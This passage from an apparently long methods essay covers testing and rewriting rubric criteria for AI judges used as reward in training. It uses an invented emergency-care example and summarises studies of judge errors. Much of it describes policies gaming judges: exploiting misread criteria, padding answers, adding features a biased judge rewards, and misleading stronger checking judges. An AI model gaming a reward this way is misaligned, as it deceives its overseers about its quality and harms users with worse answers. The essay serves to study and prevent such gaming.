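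This is convincing about how to score a model's answers, but it doesn't show that judges are insensitive to wording. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions that the models answered, not the instructions that the judge followed. Their judge was also given the correct answer, which made its task easier than deciding whether advice about a headache is specific enough. Bellibatlu and colleagues make the first point in their reply, arguing that if a judge removes a benchmark's sensitivity to wording, someone still has to measure the judge's own sensitivity.

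*JudgeSense* also replies that its strict reading of the judge's output protects it from the problem Hua and colleagues describe. This part of the reply is weaker, because Hua and colleagues object to strictness itself, and *JudgeSense* counts an answer that its program can't read as a disagreement. On the relevance task, for example, the program couldn't read 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers under one set of wordings and 12% under the other. The apparent effect of 0.158 is therefore little evidence of how the judge understood the question, and *JudgeSense* sets that result aside. On coherence, where *JudgeSense* found its largest effect, fewer than 1% of any judge's answers were unreadable, so the objection can't explain that effect.

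Before counting changed verdicts, the tester should separately count the outputs under each wording that contain no readable verdict. Otherwise, if a rewording leads the judge to write "The criterion is satisfied" instead of "true", the tester could mistake a change in format for a change in verdict.

### Diagnosing the emergency-care judge

Suppose the author's 100 development cases give these invented results.

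| Version of the criterion | Verdicts that differ from the first run | Verdicts that match the author's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Author's wording, first run | – | 78 |
| Author's wording, second run | 4 | 78 |
| "From the response, the user learns when to seek emergency care." | 6 | 76 |
| "The response tells the user which symptoms call for emergency care." | 21 | 93 |

The author's wording has a repeat agreement of 96%. Assuming that the rearranged sentence repeats equally well, rearranging lowers agreement by two percentage points. With 100 cases, the standard error of that difference is about three points, so the difference is not good evidence that surface form matters. A sample this size can only reveal a large drop. Even with up to 250 items per task, 36 of the 87 results that Bellibatlu and colleagues interpreted were too imprecise to detect an effect of the size they found.

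Replacing "when" changes 21 verdicts, far more than noise or rearrangement does. Eighteen of the changes correct an error and three introduce one. Sensitivity to surface form alone would not tend to move verdicts towards the author's labels. If most of the 18 are responses like "Call an ambulance now", which the judge credited until the criterion mentioned symptoms, the judge had been reading "when" as "how soon".

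Measuring the judge's stability would not have revealed this. Its verdicts were consistent on 96 cases but matched the author's on only 78. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a judge gets a perfect score on their measure even if it is wrong on every item, as long as it is wrong in the same way under both wordings. Someone who chose a judge for its stability alone might pick the one that misreads the criterion most consistently.

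Stability and agreement with the author therefore have to be considered together. In the table below, "stable" means that repeat agreement is at least 0.90 and agreement across rewordings is only slightly lower.

| Judge's verdicts | Usually match the author's labels | Often differ from the author's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The judge applies the criterion as intended on these cases. Minimal pairs can check that it isn't right for the wrong reason. | The judge misreads a word or misapplies the criterion in a regular way, or the wording omits something the author meant. Replacing the suspected word and reading the rationales can separate these. |
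| Change when the wording changes, but not when the same prompt runs again | The judge depends on surface form, or the wordings differ in meaning. A person should compare the wordings before anyone blames the judge. | One wording may convey the intention better. If changes favour the author's labels under that wording, suspect a misreading of the other. If they go both ways, suspect surface form. |
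| Change when the same prompt runs again | The judge is unsure about these cases but usually right. A majority vote over several runs should help. | No diagnosis yet, because noise can hide both a misreading and sensitivity to wording. Run each case many times and examine the majority verdicts. |

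## What a model in training does with the gap

The development cases are ordinary responses, so a judge's error rate on them applies only to responses of that kind. During training, a policy moves away from such responses and writes more and more of whatever the judge credits, including what it credits by mistake.

### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose 2% of the policy's answers about headaches name a warning sign and then say "seek urgent medical attention", and the judge wrongly credits nine in ten of them. Before training, the mistake affects 1.8% of answers, so a sample of 100 might contain one or two. If training raises the share of answers that use this pattern to 60%, the mistake affects 54%, even though the judge's error rate on such answers hasn't changed. This is specification gaming, and it requires no plan to deceive, because training reinforces any response that scores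 above its group's average.

For an error to spread this way, the policy has to produce the flawed response now and then, and the judge has to credit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a measure called exposure. If a training step samples $N$ responses, the policy produces the flaw with probability $p$ and the judge credits it with probability $f$, then

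$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

is the average number of wrong rewards per step. With 256 responses per step, as in their experiments, the headache phrase has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.9, or about 4.6. A flaw that the judge credits every time but the policy produces once in 10,000 responses has an exposure of about 0.03, and training may never find it.

The effect of each wrong reward depends on the other responses in the group. Lyu and colleagues compared eight responses per prompt, each with a reward of 1 or 0. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of them, an accepted response gets an advantage (the number that sets how strongly training reinforces it) of

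$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems, which gives an accepted response an advantage of about 1.9, and nearly two-thirds on easy problems, which gives it an advantage of about 0.7. All the gaming in these experiments happened on hard problems. A misreading should likewise do the most damage on a criterion that few responses meet, because a response wrongly credited with meeting it gets a large advantage.

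*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows how much a judge's error rate can rise during training. Wang trained two small models on school maths problems, with rewards from judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Each judge's pass mark was fixed at the start. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the judges passed 16% to 56% of wrong answers before training and 47% to 99% late in training. In one combination, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In one typical wrong answer, the reasoning is correct until the last line, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

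Better judges passed fewer wrong answers, but even the best one passed about half by the end. A control run that rewarded correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by five percentage points but did not detectably raise the smaller one's. The judge may therefore have little to do with the smaller policy's failure to improve, though it is clearly part of why more of that policy's wrong answers passed over time.

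### Measuring wrong credits during training

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the same process with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, four times, once for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and training judge (the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B). The medical runs used 12,519 prompts and the science runs 19,806, each with its own rubric. Every 25 training steps, the training judge and the reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the model's responses to the same 300 test prompts. The panel's scores did not affect the reward.

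The weak judge looked usable on the untrained model's responses. In 10.3% of medical verdicts and 19.8% of science verdicts, it credited a criterion that the panel's majority rejected. The strong judge did so in 4.8% of medical verdicts and 5.5% of science verdicts.

To see what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous check, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With $w_k$ as the criterion's weight, and sums over every criterion of every test prompt,

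$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits 40 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 18 of them. The exploitation rate is 18/40, or 45%. If the 18 had a weight of 5 and the other 22 a weight of 3, the rate would be 90/156, or 58%. If two panel members reject a criterion and one accepts it, the judge's credit doesn't count as wrong, which makes the measure conservative.

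| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, about two-thirds of the medical policy's gain late in training was credit that no panel member would have given. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

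The rate can rise without gaming getting worse, because once real improvement runs out, the remaining new credits will be mostly mistakes. For example, 16 wrong credits out of 24 gives a rate of 67%, although 16 is fewer than 18. The scores are better evidence. The weak judge's reward kept rising to the end of training while the panel's levelled off. HealthBench, with a different model as grader, showed the same split. The medical policy trained on the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper says a quarter). The policy trained on the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Each setting had only one training run, so the differences include some luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the main result, which held across three policy sizes.

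### Three kinds of wrong credit

The 53,447 wrong credits from these runs fall into three types of similar size. The examples below apply them to the emergency-care criterion.

| Type | Share | What the judge does | Response it wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Accepts one required part and skips another | "A sudden, severe headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain." |
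| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | Fills in a claim that the response never makes | "Doctors usually want to scan people with a sudden, severe headache within hours." |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | Accepts a related idea, or anything on the right topic | "It's important to know when a headache needs medical help." |

The second type also covers responses that make the main claim but leave out a required reason or qualifier, as in "Some headaches need emergency care." These made up 16.6% of all wrong credits.

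One response can fit two types of error. If the judge's rationale for the first example mentions only the warning sign, the judge skipped the instruction, but if it adds "so the user will know to go to hospital", the judge filled in the instruction itself. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the errors using the judge's and the panel's explanations, so the shares are only as reliable as those explanations, which may leave out the actual reasons for the verdict.

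The judge wrongly gave the policy credit more often as training went on, but the mix of error types hardly changed. The types a tester finds before training are therefore the ones likely to become more common. The test cases should include several minimal pairs for each type, with different warning signs and phrasing. The responses in the table can serve as the failing halves of these pairs.

### What the author left out

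A judge that reads every criterion correctly can still reward bad responses. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy got worse.

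| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics seem to explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. Over training, responses nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

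The judges working "without the rubric" still had instructions to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. These instructions were in effect a second rubric that emphasized what the first one lacked. Judges without them might have rated the long answers higher. The link between the rubrics' design and the decline is also only a correlation, since nobody trained a policy on the same rubrics with more penalties added. On HealthBench, whose criteria put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

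The emergency-care criterion has an omission of this kind. A response could list twenty symptoms, including tiredness and dislike of bright light, and tell the user to go to the emergency department with any of them. It would meet both the criterion and the intent statement, which requires at least one correct warning sign with an instruction to go immediately. But it would send almost everyone with a headache to hospital, and the author rejected "Call an ambulance now" for the same reason.

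No interview about the existing wording would reveal this problem, because the judge's reading already matches the author's account. The judge would explain the criterion perfectly and still credit the response. A tester could ask whether a long list of harmless symptoms should count, but would have to think of that case without help from the interview.

It works better to look for bad responses that pass. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write a response that satisfies every criterion but fails the user, and a second model confirm the defect before anyone changes the rubric. Rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt scored the better of two responses higher 70.1% of the time. This rose to 71.7% when the first model only described possible defects, and to 77.1% when it wrote responses that had them. This suggests that a rubric's author should read high-scoring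 responses in full and ask whether they would help the user, because questions about the wording can't replace that check.

### Which biases a policy finds first

Some flaws in a judge spread within a few dozen training steps and others never do. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the difference with CHERRL, an environment in which researchers know the judge's bias because they put it there. One judge scores a response against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus if the response has some irrelevant feature:

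$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. If the total rises while the clean score doesn't, the increase comes from the policy getting the bonus more often.

The researchers tested four features (particular words, a fixed layout, good wishes to the reader, and praise for the response itself) on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. Gaming appeared in six of the eight combinations. For each, the researchers used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a good response divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses.

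| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Gaming began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good wishes | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, features that appeared alongside good work spread sooner, presumably because training reinforced both. The two combinations of feature and task without gaming were good wishes in instruction following and a fixed layout in health. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced the feature in either case.

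In the invented counts used earlier to infer the rule of a judge that reads "when" as "how soon", urgent wording appears in 30 of the 50 responses that the author credits and 20 of the 40 that the author rejects. The odds ratio is (30/20) / (20/20), or 1.5. If the pattern in CHERRL holds, a policy would start exploiting this misreading early.

Gaming kept the policies from learning some of what training should have taught them. On a test of following instructions, the policy trained without a bonus scored 33.3, while those trained with one scored 23.7 to 27.3, below the untrained model's 31.7. On health questions, the policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4 and the three trained with one scored 36.1 to 44.4. Two of those three still beat the untrained model's 42.8, so a policy can game the reward and improve in the same run.

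CHERRL makes gaming easy to see but is less realistic. It adds a bonus for a simple feature, whereas a misread word affects only some responses and often comes with a plausible rationale. The main experiments used a single four-billion-parameter policy and tested one bias at a time. The "clean" score also came from an AI judge, which may have its own faults, and six cases are weak support for a general rule about timing.

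### Removing criteria at random

A rubric that stays the same throughout training rewards the same shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, and evaluation uses the full rubric. The researchers trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored responses to new prompts with different rubrics.

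Without dropout, the two judges' scores rose together and then separated. In medicine the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. These are the results for the largest policy, which has eight billion parameters:

| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, half dropped | Science, no dropout | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
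| Stronger judge's score at its peak | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Stronger judge's average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Criteria that only the training judge credits | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. In medicine, stopping at step 240 would have worked about as well, if someone was checking with a better judge. Dropping 30% to 50% of criteria generally helped, but dropping 60% scored slightly lower than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left. A variant that drops near-duplicate criteria together did better still in the reported comparisons.

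The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter policy twice with half the criteria dropped. Late in training, the stronger judge's scores averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The main results use the first run, and its three-point gain disappeared in the second. The gain in science is larger, at seven points, but it comes from single runs.

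Dropout also can't correct a misreading. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that, on average over the random choices, dropout changes only the scale of a response's advantage over its group (before training standardises the rewards). They attribute its benefit to noisier rewards for responses that depend on one criterion, which slow the policy in exploiting that criterion. A judge that reads "when" as "how soon" will still give the wrong credit at every step that includes the emergency-care criterion. Even with half the criteria dropped, the training judge credited 30% to 37% of all criteria against the stronger judge's verdict.

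### Retesting as the policy changes

Tests on ordinary responses are not enough, so before training the tester can also sample several hundred responses from the policy and count how often each known flaw occurs. The table combines the judge's rates from the earlier test of different endings with invented frequencies for the flaws. It assumes the judge credits 30% of all responses on this criterion.

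| Ending after the warning sign | Share of the policy's responses | Judge credits | Wrong credits per 1,000 responses | Likely effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "see your GP this week" | 30% | 10% | 30 | Less common, since the average response earns more |
| "get a same-day appointment" | 10% | 40% | 40 | Slightly more common |
| "seek urgent medical attention" | 2% | 90% | 18 | Much more common |

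The ending that currently gets the fewest wrong credits is the most likely to take over. Lyu and colleagues saw the reverse in one run. The flaw with the highest exposure never spread because the judge accepted it 30% of the time, barely more often than the 26% for responses in general. The prediction is rough for a rubric because the other criteria also affect each response's reward.

Once training starts, the tester should repeat the check on responses from successive checkpoints (saved copies of the policy), perhaps every 20 to 25 steps as in these studies. New credits deserve the most attention. The author labels a sample of them, mixed with responses the judge rejected, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the author rejects 18 of 40 new credits, the estimated exploitation rate is 45%, with a Wilson interval from about 31% to 60%. This estimate is precise enough to show a serious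 problem but not to detect a modest rise between two checkpoints. The tester then adds the wrongly credited responses to the development cases.

The author can also look for omissions by comparing whole responses from the original model and the current policy, without using the rubric or knowing which model wrote which. If the author keeps preferring the original's responses while the reward rises, the rubric is missing something.

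A stronger judge can help choose which responses the author reads, but it shouldn't replace the author. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, describes policies trained on the verdicts of reasoning judges. The policies' responses also misled the stronger judge meant to check them, and reached an 89.6% win rate in creative writing on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that can suggest when to check and needs no other judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the tester compares their probability under the policy with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's reward did not indicate when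 to stop. The signal probably can't detect an omission in the rubric, because it treats responses written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal.

Wang, Hao and colleagues had an AI agent read training logs that contained prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores but not the hidden bonus. The agent compared early responses with late ones and found gaming in all six runs. Its estimates of when the gaming began were an average of 20 steps from the reference point. Monitors that examined each step separately missed gaming in three of the six runs. However, the agent was looking for simple features that eventually appeared in many responses, and a subtle misreading may be harder to detect in the logs.

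At least one developer already tests for shortcuts before and during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained for agent tasks, describes searching the training environments for shortcuts, closing them, and then auditing the policy's work throughout training in case it found others. Work with confirmed gaming earned no reward, and its share stayed below 2%, counting only what the checks caught.

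### Whether pretesting reduces gaming

Pretesting can show that a judge misreads a criterion, but correcting the misreading may not reduce gaming, because the policy may start exploiting another flaw. No published study appears to have tested directly whether it does, though two have tested parts of the idea.

Lyu and colleagues asked whether an audit before training can predict which flaw a policy will exploit. They used seven judges that compared a maths answer with the correct one, and 14 kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept. Gaming occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw with the highest exposure spread first in all 12, while the flaw that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. A judge's overall accuracy did not predict gaming. On hard problems, a judge that was right 97.9% of the time led to gaming in all three of its runs, while one that was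 right 93.3% of the time led to gaming in one of three.

Predicting the flaw was more successful than preventing gaming. In two further runs, the researchers blocked the flaw that had spread first, but the policy moved to a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

These results come from a small policy and from answers with no content. The policy almost never produced such answers by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers first had to train it to produce them. Models often write vague sentences about urgent care without such training, so gaming of a misread criterion could start more easily than in this experiment.

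Yang, Zhang and colleagues then tested their repaired rubrics in training. They trained three small models on 2,000 user requests, using rubrics from five methods, and evaluated each model on five measures. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. On a benchmark that corrects for length, the smallest model won 24.3% of comparisons when trained with repaired rubrics and 18.2% when trained with rubrics written in one attempt. The difference was much smaller for the strongest model, which won 42.4% and 41.7%.

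The researchers rightly call this only "indirect evidence" of less gaming, because they had another AI judge rate the quality of the final responses and didn't count wrong credits during training. Their repairs also targeted omissions and loose wording in rubrics that a model had written, so no human author's intention was involved. A direct test would train two copies of one policy with the same judge and the same starting responses, one on the original emergency-care criterion and the other on a pretested version. The criterion's author would then label the new credits in both runs without knowing which run they came from.

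## Rewriting the criterion and testing it again

Before anyone trains on a pretested criterion, someone has to use the test results to revise its wording. Adding a sentence to forbid each wrong verdict often won't help, because the four faults that can cause a wrong verdict need different remedies, and some have nothing to do with the wording.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| What the tests showed | Remedy | For the emergency-care criterion |
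|---|---|---|
| The author can't say whether a response should pass | Decide, and add the ruling to the intent statement | Rule on the response that lists twenty symptoms, most of them harmless |
| A response meets every word but not the intention | Add what the wording omits | Require a warning sign, so that "if you are worried" fails |
| Restatements and verdicts both give a word the wrong meaning | Replace the word or define it | Swap "when" for a phrase about symptoms |
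| The judge understands a term but draws its limit in the wrong place | Add contrasting examples | "Go to the emergency department now" passes and "seek urgent medical attention" fails |
| The judge accepts one required part without the other | Ask about each part separately and require both | One question about the sign and one about the instruction |
| The judge states the right rule and then breaks it | Change the output format, take a majority over several runs, or replace the judge | Leave the wording alone |

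The author has to decide what they intend first, because every other remedy depends on it. The response with twenty symptoms meets the current intent statement. The author might decide that it should keep this credit but lose some under a new penalty criterion: "The response sends the user to the emergency department for a symptom that ordinary headaches often cause." The new requirement then gets its own verdict, which the author can test separately.

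The judge can answer two questions about the emergency-care criterion, and a program can give credit only if both answers are yes. Splitting it into two separate criteria would give some credit to a response that meets only one of them. The question about the instruction must ask whether the response sends the user to hospital because of the sign. Otherwise, both answers would be yes for "Go to hospital at once if you are worried. Flu can cause a stiff neck and a fever."

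Requiring both answers denies credit to some good responses. Suppose the judge answers each question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. A response that lacks the instruction then gets credit about 5% of the time (0.95 × 0.05), while a good response gets it only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Denying some good responses credit is usually acceptable in training, where a policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly credits.

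*Agreement Without Alignment* includes an example of the fault in the last row. A response fails one HealthBench criterion if it asks the user for more information. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response made up entirely of such questions, it explained that the response failed but marked the criterion as met. Adding a definition would not correct this error, but the judge could instead report whether the response asks for information, and a program could convert that answer into a pass or a fail.

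### What definitions did for survey answers

The best human evidence that definitions help comes from survey interviews. In strictly standardised interviewing, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written and, if the respondent asks what it means, replies "whatever it means to you". A 1997 experiment by Schober and Conrad compared this with interviews in which the interviewer explained the official definitions on request and whenever the respondent seemed to need it. The respondents answered for fictional people, so the researchers knew the correct answers. One of these people, Pat, babysits for several families, which the official definition counts as one job.

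Conrad's *Conversational Interviewing* reports nearly perfect accuracy with or without explanations when the question clearly fitted the situation, and a gain of almost 60% from explanations when it did not. In those difficult situations, according to *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004), 27% of answers were correct without explanations and 87% with them, a gain of 60 percentage points. The researchers deliberately made half the situations difficult, so explanations would improve accuracy less in an ordinary survey. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) reports that conversational interviewing also produced better answers in a national face-to-face survey.

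People often didn't realise they needed help. Respondents who could ask for an explanation did so on only 47% of the difficult questions. A judge that returns only a verdict can't ask, so the prompt has to include any definition the judge needs.

The definition also has to address the actual difficulty. When interviewers read out only irrelevant parts of a definition, respondents answered 15 of 46 difficult questions correctly (33%), hardly better than with no explanation. The explanations also lengthened the median interview from 3.4 to 11.5 minutes. Extra words add far less time with an AI judge, but it may overlook them, as the census householders did with the official definition of a room. It seems best to define only the terms that the tests show the judge misreads, and to leave the rest in the intent statement.

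In a later study, however, Conrad and Schober interviewed a national sample twice and concluded that pretesting and rewording alone could not easily remove misunderstandings. An interviewer can fit an explanation to one person's circumstances, but a question's wording has to work for everyone. A criterion has the same limitation because its author can't foresee every response.

### Which edits bring judges closer to people

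Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several edits to rubrics for school essays and for chatbots' ability to follow instructions. They measured agreement between human and AI raters with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters rank the same responses. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The last column of the table gives the results when three scored examples and some context are added to the prompt.

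| Task and judge | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion | One call per criterion, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Word choice in one set of essays, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Following instructions, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

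Asking each question in a separate call helped a lot on the instruction task, where both judges leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered every question at once. It helped less on essays, and GPT-4o did better with a single call on a few criteria. Examples and context helped GPT-4o judge word choice but made Llama worse at it. They made no clear difference on the instruction task, perhaps because the examples came from other instructions with different criteria. An author adding examples to the emergency-care criterion should therefore take them from answers about headaches.

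*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two edits to human-written criteria for long research reports. Adding short examples in brackets raised the judge's agreement with human graders by 1 to 4 points on macro-F1. Having a language model expand the criteria with qualifiers and more examples lowered it by 15 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues think the expansions changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. The human graders were presumably applying the original wording, so a judge that faithfully followed a stricter expansion would also have been counted as wrong. Even so, the drop is a reason to check any model-written expansion against the intent statement.

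The wording of an example can also trigger a rule in the grading prompt. If the prompt has an exception for "such as", like Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt, adding "such as a stiff neck" to a criterion with two required parts might lead the judge to accept either part alone. Using complete responses marked as passing or failing as examples avoids this problem.

An edit that improves a judge's overall accuracy usually also makes some correct verdicts wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch gave a judge five graded examples before it marked students' chemistry answers. Its accuracy on 819 held-out decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, with 54 verdicts corrected and 32 newly wrong.

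More structure doesn't reliably help either. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of having models score open-ended work and compared the scores with expert grades. A single plain rubric reduced error the most, while breaking the rubric into smaller criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. The models had to produce one overall score, so the result isn't evidence against scoring existing criteria in separate calls. But it suggests splitting a criterion only when tests show that the judge is skipping part of it.

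### The rewritten criterion on held-out cases

After working through the development cases, the author might arrive at this:

> The response names at least one symptom that distinguishes a dangerous headache from an ordinary one, and tells the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department immediately if they have that symptom. Telling the user to see a doctor or seek urgent medical attention is not enough.

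The criterion has grown from 10 words to 51, and each addition addresses a fault found in the tests. The new version removes "when", makes the warning sign explicit, uses "that symptom" to link the sign to the instruction, and ends with a sentence stating the limit that the judge had drawn in the wrong place.

The author now uses the 100 held-out responses for the first time. The judge scores each response five times under each wording, and the author takes the majority verdict to limit the effect of random variation on the comparison. These results are invented.

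| | Original wording | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the author credits that the judge also credits | 37 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Responses the author rejects that the judge credits | 19 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Verdicts that match the author's | 78 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

The rewrite corrects 14 verdicts and spoils one. Here are four of the responses.

| Held-out response | Author | Original wording | Rewritten criterion |
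|---|---|---|---|
| "If it hasn't gone by midnight, call an ambulance." | Not met | Met | Not met |
| "A headache that peaks within seconds needs urgent medical attention." | Not met | Met | Not met |
| "If you're feverish and can't bend your neck, have someone drive you to hospital right now." | Met | Met | **Not met** |
| "Sudden, severe pain can mean a bleed, which doctors treat as an emergency." | Not met | Met | Met |

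The rewrite makes the third case worse because the judge now requires the words "emergency department" and rejects "hospital", although the author credits any instruction that would get the user there. In training, this would push the policy towards saying "emergency department", which does little harm. If the judge had instead started rejecting a common warning sign, that one wrong verdict might have been enough reason to discard the rewrite.

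The judge wrongly credits the last case under both wordings. The response never tells the user to do anything, but the judge infers an instruction. The criterion now states the need for an instruction as plainly as it can, so asking the judge to quote the text that meets each part of the criterion, or trying a different judge, is more likely to help than a third wording.

A gain of 13 verdicts looks decisive, but the 100 responses answer only 20 questions, and responses to one question tend to succeed or fail together. Rao and Callison-Burch decline to run a significance test on individual decisions for this reason. The author can compare questions instead. Suppose the rewrite does better on nine questions, worse on one and equally well on ten. If it made no real difference, each of the ten unequal questions would be as likely to favour either wording, and the probability of a split at least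 this uneven would be

$$\frac{2\left[\binom{10}{0}+\binom{10}{1}\right]}{2^{10}} = \frac{22}{1024} \approx 0.02$$

This is good evidence of an improvement, though weaker than the count of verdicts suggests.

### Why agreement among judges can't guide the rewrite

Repairing a rubric using only the judges' disagreements would save the time needed to label hundreds of responses. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim tested this approach with five judges, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used three datasets with human labels, covering news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and dialogue replies (USR).

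An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first divided the SummEval and USR rubrics into short clauses but left HealthBench's 34 criteria as they were. All five judges applied every clause to a development set, and the researchers calculated how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts. The editor then rewrote each of the most disputed clauses once, using the judges' rationales and the cases they had disagreed on, without access to any human labels.

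Any rewriting might raise agreement, so the researchers added a control in which the same editor rewrote 23 clauses chosen at random from those it had not selected, matching the 23 it had selected and rewritten. Judges then scored separate evaluation cases with the original and edited rubrics.

The researchers measured agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

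where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed and $D_e$ the disagreement that chance would produce. Before scoring the evaluation cases, they decided to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. The table shows the effect of editing the disputed clauses.

| Dataset | Agreement among judges, compared with the original | Agreement among judges, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
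|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses clearly raised agreement among the judges more than the same kind of edit to other clauses (the control edits), which had little effect, but it did not bring the judges closer to the experts. On the other two datasets, no gain in agreement among judges met the standard. The fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench was not significant after correcting for nine tests. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more after the control edits than after the targeted ones, although each difference could be zero.

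Rewriting a criterion can make judges agree more without making them more accurate. Suppose the criterion is "says when to seek emergency care", and its author means "with which symptoms". Two of five judges read "when" that way, and the other three read it as "how soon". On the response "Call an ambulance now", four of the ten pairs of judges agree, and two of the five judges match the author. Changing the criterion to "says how soon to seek emergency care" or "says which symptoms call for emergency care" would bring all ten pairs into agreement, but the first would make every judge wrong and the second would make every judge right. An editor couldn't tell from the judges' verdicts which to choose.

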